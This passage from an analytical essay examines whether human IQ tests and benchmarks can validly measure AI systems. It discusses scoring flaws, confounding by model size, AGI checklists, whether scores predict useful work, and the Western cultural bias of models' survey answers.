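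Immigrants who took early intelligence tests probably scored too low because they had encountered too little of the material, whereas a model's score is likely to be too high because its training data often includes too much of it.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question in a thousand forms without one attempt affecting the next, or train two copies on different texts and compare them, which they could never do with an immigrant. Sühr and colleagues want to use these methods to build new tests, perhaps of traits that people don't have. They do not yet offer such a test, so anyone who followed their advice today would have to give up the old tests without a replacement.

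They extend the criticism to tests written for AI systems, usually called benchmarks. MMLU, a popular benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose model A gets 80% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right, while model B gets 60% and 90%. If every question counts equally, A scores 76% and B scores 64%. If the two subjects count equally, A scores 65% and B scores 75%. Neither average is a better measure of a model's intelligence than the other.

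Sühr and colleagues still think benchmarks are useful for ranking models. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. The order seems to stay stable only if the models learned from the same data, so benchmarks can't be used in the same way to rank models against people.

### What Reddy's scores show

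Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, reports what looks like dramatic evidence for the same position. Models with estimated IQs between 85 and 121 supposedly got almost no knowledge questions right under strict marking. That claim appears in the study's summary, but its detailed results show the reverse:

| Ability | Correct by exact match | Correct according to an AI judge |
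|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 32–58% | 44–84% |
| Knowledge | 100% | 25–62% |
| Mathematics | 24–30% | 46–99% |
| Reading and writing | 0–20% | 0–84% |

"Exact match" means a program gives credit only if the answer is identical to the expected one. If the expected answer is "Paris" and a model writes that the capital of France is Paris, the program gives no credit. A psychologist using the Wechsler manual would not mark a person this way. Developers train models to answer in full sentences, so exact match can mark their correct answers wrong. This probably explains much of the gap in mathematics and reading.

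The rule can't explain why the judge rejected many knowledge answers that the program had accepted, because an answer identical to the correct one should also satisfy the judge. The most likely cause is a fault in the marking, such as a program that accepted every answer. Reddy instead blames the human theory of abilities, after calculating that the chance of eight models all getting perfect scores was about 1 in 10<sup>120</sup>. That calculation treats each answer as a coin toss, which is wrong for a model that knows the facts.

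The IQs are no more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an IQ of 121.4 by one formula and 80.7 by another. The judge rated Claude 3 Opus above Gemini on all four abilities, yet Claude 3 Opus got an IQ of 85. Reddy's results are a good warning about careless scoring, but they have little bearing on whether a carefully marked human test could work for a model.

### Ability or size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, raises a better-founded doubt. Psychologists who study models often look for a few hidden abilities to explain why scores on many benchmarks rise together. Kearns found that the main "ability" this method extracts is often just the size of the model.

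Suppose that scores on two benchmarks each correlate 0.8 with model size and have nothing else in common. They would still correlate 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) with each other, and a psychologist who saw only the scores might conclude that both benchmarks require the same ability. Terman had a similar problem when he mixed children of different ages.

Computer scientists, by contrast, tend to predict scores from an AI system's size but take little account of errors in the benchmarks, such as wrong answer keys. Kearns combined the two approaches in a statistical model where size affects several capabilities, and the capabilities affect the scores, with some error in each. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than the psychologists' method did. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the calculation better than the computer scientists' method did.

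This is decent evidence that the capabilities are more than summaries of particular benchmarks. But the tasks Kearns left out were also benchmark tasks. Kearns points out that users care whether a system can do their taxes or teach their children mathematics, and these results don't show whether it can.

### Human abilities as a checklist

Other researchers keep the psychologists' list of human abilities but do not use an IQ score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised ability, and makes each worth 10 points.

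| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A checklist avoids part of the objection from Sühr and colleagues. If a user asks for yesterday's grocery list and the model can't recall it, the model has failed at something useful, regardless of how its other scores correlate. The two positions are also closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both. But claiming that 100 points would amount to general intelligence still assumes that a list based on differences between people covers what matters in a machine.

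The "well-educated adult" is also an ideal; no one tested a reference group of such adults. The sample questions ask for the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto (a way of posing figures) in ancient sculpture. Many graduates would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents mastery of everything on the list, not just a college degree. They acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral.

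Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories would get nine points for the two combined, even though a system that can't retain anything new hardly seems generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about their own total and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside it. GPT-5's 57 points are a poor guide to current systems because OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

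Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a more demanding procedure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They draw up their own list of ten faculties, including social understanding and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). They want to test systems on private tasks that no model has trained on, and to have people do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. So far they have published score profiles only for imaginary systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest to build the tests in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

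This plan meets several of the demands made by Sühr and colleagues, since it calls for new tasks and requires researchers to report construct validity as a source of uncertainty. But it still measures machines against people. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That is sensible for judging a system meant for office work, but it leaves out people like the villagers Luria interviewed, whose answers showed that some reasoning tasks also depend on schooling. If a system beat 99% of the sample, the result would apply only to adults with at least a secondary education.

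Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, also thinks that reports of AI systems' IQs mislead the public, but prefers a single definition of intelligence for people and machines to separate tests for machines. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future and to benefit from the predictions. The words in such a definition must mean the same thing for people and machines. Chen points out that "memory" does not, since we can say that a computer's memory is full or add more of it.

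### Predicting useful work

A practical person might not care what a test measures. If the models with the highest scores also draft the best contracts, a law firm can use the scores to choose a model, even if "intelligence" is the wrong name for what they measure. Binet's tests had a similar justification, since they helped identify children who would struggle at school.

Neither group claims this for its checklist. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their score does not directly predict automation or economic effects. Burnell and colleagues hope that a profile will help explain a system's failures, but insist that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the actual job.

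There is little evidence that intelligence-style tests predict how well AI systems do useful work, and some evidence that they don't. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' results on the ARC puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles were not necessarily the ones people preferred. The puzzle scores were also a poor guide to how well models answered questions, extracted information from text and wrote programs. Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure how well a model does across a wide range of tasks instead of trying to measure its intelligence. Their comparison is suggestive, though people may vote for a pleasant answer over a correct one, and the other tasks were also benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 would also have been a poor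 guide to how well it does mathematics.

Even a strong correlation between test scores and useful work could mislead a buyer. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so nearly any test will predict performance across models released between 2023 and 2026. A firm choosing among this year's models needs a test that can tell those models apart, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking.

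Testing AI systems on the work itself avoids the problem. The University of Sydney (2026) describes GDPval, a benchmark whose tasks come from real work products such as project documents and data analyses. The university also advises people to write their own tests, because a famous exam may have little to do with their jobs. For example, mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam.

### Whose answers models give

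Comparisons with "human" performance also don't specify which humans are meant. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of one of OpenAI's GPT models to World Values Survey questions with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The survey covers matters such as religion, family, trust and politics, and they asked the model each question 1,000 times.

They calculated how closely the model's average answers followed those of each nation's people, then compared this resemblance with a published measure of the nation's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 nations with data, the correlation was −0.70, so the model tended to resemble people less the further their culture was from America's. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan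 and Kyrgyzstan.

Atari and colleagues attribute the pattern to training text that comes mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. That is plausible, but resemblance to the model also correlated with national income (0.85) and internet use (0.69). These factors are so closely related that the survey can't show which matters. On some dimensions, the model did not resemble any nation.

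Later results are mostly similar. The Economist gave the survey to 25 leading models, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026). The investor Tunguz writes that most models favoured individual self-expression over collective basic needs, though their results were surprisingly far apart. Two of the most extreme models, one from Google and the other from the Chinese company Alibaba, had results close to each other.

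The language of a question has some effect on a model's answers. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 survey items to four models in English and two forms of written Chinese, and the answers depended more on the language than on the model. But using a different language does not necessarily bring a model's answers closer to those of the people who speak that language. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a model's moral judgments in several languages with survey data and found that the judgments varied but still matched those of Western, educated countries best.

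### Raised on the same text

None of these surveys measures ability, since a question about religion has no correct answer. Another of Atari and colleagues' experiments comes closer to measuring ability. They gave the model sets of three words, such as *shampoo*, *hair* and *beard*, and asked which two were most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. The model paired words by category about as often as people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland did. Nearly all the people in the comparison had taken the test on a website, so it is weak evidence about people who are rarely online.

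This habit earns points on the Wechsler similarities subtest. A model trained on schoolbooks and encyclopedias would gain the marks that Rakmat, the peasant who kept the log with the saw, would have lost for his way of sorting. Training can also help with the content of questions. The Army Alpha's question about Crisco would be easy for a model trained on American newspapers.

A test that favours people raised on a body of text should therefore also favour a machine trained on it, at least where the questions use words. The advantage doesn't extend to everything those people learned from handling objects and looking at pictures. The models that took both parts of the Wechsler scale in 2024 did far worse on the perceptual part than on the verbal one. The advantage also isn't limited to one culture, since a model may have trained on more text about Ethiopian cooking than most Americans will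 ever read.

Researchers could measure how much a model's score depends on familiar text by writing two sets of questions, one about places covered heavily on the web and one about places with little written about them. They would first check that local people found the questions about their own area equally hard in both sets. If familiar text accounts for much of the model's score, the model should do clearly worse on the second set, as an outsider would. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with reasoning problems that have the same structure but different settings, giving the model every fact it needs. If it still did worse on problems set in the less familiar places, its reasoning scores would also depend partly on the setting.
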